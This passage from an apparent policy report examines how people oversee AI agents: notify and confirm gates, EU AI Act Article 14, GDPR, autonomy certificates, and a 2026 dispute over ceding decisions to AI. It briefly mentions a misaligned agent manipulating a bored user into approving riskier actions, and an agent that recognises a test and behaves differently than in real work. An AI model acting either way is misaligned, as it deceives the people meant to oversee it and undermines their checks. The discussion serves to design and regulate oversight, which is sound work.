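These rules describe how Microsoft wants its models to behave, so a company would still need software outside the model to hold risky actions. Hennis recommends treating the code as evidence of the vendor's position, not as a control. A buyer could test some of it, for example by checking whether an agent stops at the agreed point.

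The draft also doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so two features of one product could follow different rules. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company isn't yet using the principles in training. Microsoft plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

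### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to AI systems far more capable than themselves. Axios reported on 25 November, in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

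Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI", Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

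The distinction separates how important a decision is from who has authority over it. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every second, and its passenger approves none of them. But the passenger chooses the destination, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. Someone could support very light gates on driving and still want people to set the rules for it. That position is compatible with the gradual approach in Anthropic's constitution.

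But many decisions fall between the two. An agent that assesses one claim for housing benefit is completing a task. If it assesses every claim in a country, its reading of an ambiguous rule becomes the policy, even though nobody voted for it. Even if each decision is accurate and easy to appeal, officials could gradually lose the ability to do the work without the agent. A gate on each claim wouldn't prevent this, so officials would also need to review the overall pattern of decisions and keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

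### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum standards for human oversight that apply however good a system's record is. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and deciding on public benefits. A company's recruitment agent would probably be in this category, but an agent that only pays its suppliers probably wouldn't.

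The article requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The person in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A notify gate would need to support all of them:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at a notify gate |
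|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions | Notices that reveal unusual behaviour as well as routine results |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training, preferably with planted errors |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | The facts behind each action, in plain language |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An undo that still works when the person reads the notice |
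| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | A stop button that also cancels queued actions |

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by matching faces against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The check doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

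When the Act became law in 2024, these rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. On that timetable, companies have about another year to prepare a recruitment agent.

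### Could a notify gate be enough?

Notifying a person after the fact could probably satisfy Article 14 for some actions. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output in advance, and its provision for reversing an output suggests that oversight can sometimes come afterwards. Lawmakers also wrote an explicit approval requirement where they wanted one, in the two-person check. But oversight under the article is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a notice does little to achieve this if the harm is already permanent.

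A recruitment agent might reject applicants and send a recruiter a report every evening. If the recruiter reads it and can reopen any application before interviews begin, the company can reasonably argue that it meets Article 14. If the report arrives after someone has accepted the job, the recruiter can no longer reverse anything that matters.

Even the first version could break another law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant could well be such a decision, though there are exceptions, such as explicit consent. A confirm gate would be safer, provided that the recruiter really considers each case instead of approving 300 rejections in a minute.

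The requirement about automation bias is weaker than it may sound, because people can be aware of the bias and still have it. Few people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed deception after a general warning, so a company shouldn't rely on a similar warning in a manual. The broader requirement for effective oversight is more useful to regulators, who could ask how many planted errors the company's reviewers caught, although Article 14 doesn't specify a pass mark.

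### Autonomy certificates

Companies could also have an outside body limit an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a digital certificate that states how high an agent may operate on their five-level autonomy scale. The issuer could be a government body such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

A developer would give the issuer a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own tests and grant the certificate if the results supported the case. Otherwise, the developer could revise the agent or the evidence and apply again.

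Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for editing databases would need to renew the certificate, though a minor change could get a quicker review. Developers would store the certificate with the agent's other data so that people and other agents could read it. This would help anyone who combines agents from different companies, because a team would get nothing done if all its agents waited for instructions and could be hard to steer or audit if all were fully autonomous.

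An outside limit also protects users from their own habits. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could take advantage of a bored user and gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions. If the certificate capped the agent's level, the user couldn't raise it, provided the cap was technically enforced. A certificate by itself can't stop anyone from clicking "always allow".

It is hard to prove by testing that an agent never exceeds its level. Suppose an issuer sets 300 tasks that each require approval, and the agent asks every time. By the rule of three, it could still fail to ask in up to 1% of similar cases, or as many as 100 times in 10,000 actions. An agent that recognises the test might also ask more often than it would in real work. A hard gate in the software around the model would be easier to certify, because the issuer could inspect the code and try to get past the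 gate.

A single level for the whole agent is also a crude limit. A certificate for level 4, where the user is an approver, wouldn't by itself specify whether the accounts agent needs approval at $50 or $5,000. The most useful certificate would list the actions that always require approval, but it would take more work to write and renew. Slow renewals could also force companies to choose between an outdated agent and an uncertified one.

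### The argument against mandatory approvals

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes. In its study of how people use agents, the company argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary.

The evidence on approval fatigue supports the first part of this argument, because a law that required many more prompts could make each one less useful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in lighter rules, since it sells agents and they are more convenient when they interrupt less. But the independent studies also found that people approve many actions they should refuse.

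The second part is harder to put into practice. An inspector can check whether a payment system waits for approval, but "in a position to intervene" could describe either an attentive supervisor or someone who is asleep but reachable by phone. A regulator using this approach would need to set measurable requirements, for example for how quickly someone can stop the agent, what share of planted errors they notice, and how long each kind of action remains reversible.

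Autonomy certificates would fix more in advance than Anthropic wants, since each level prescribes a role for the user. But a certificate needn't require the user to approve every action, and a level 4 certificate wouldn't. Anthropic's objection is therefore much stronger against requiring approval for every action than against a hard gate on a few, such as large payments that go through too fast for anyone watching to stop.
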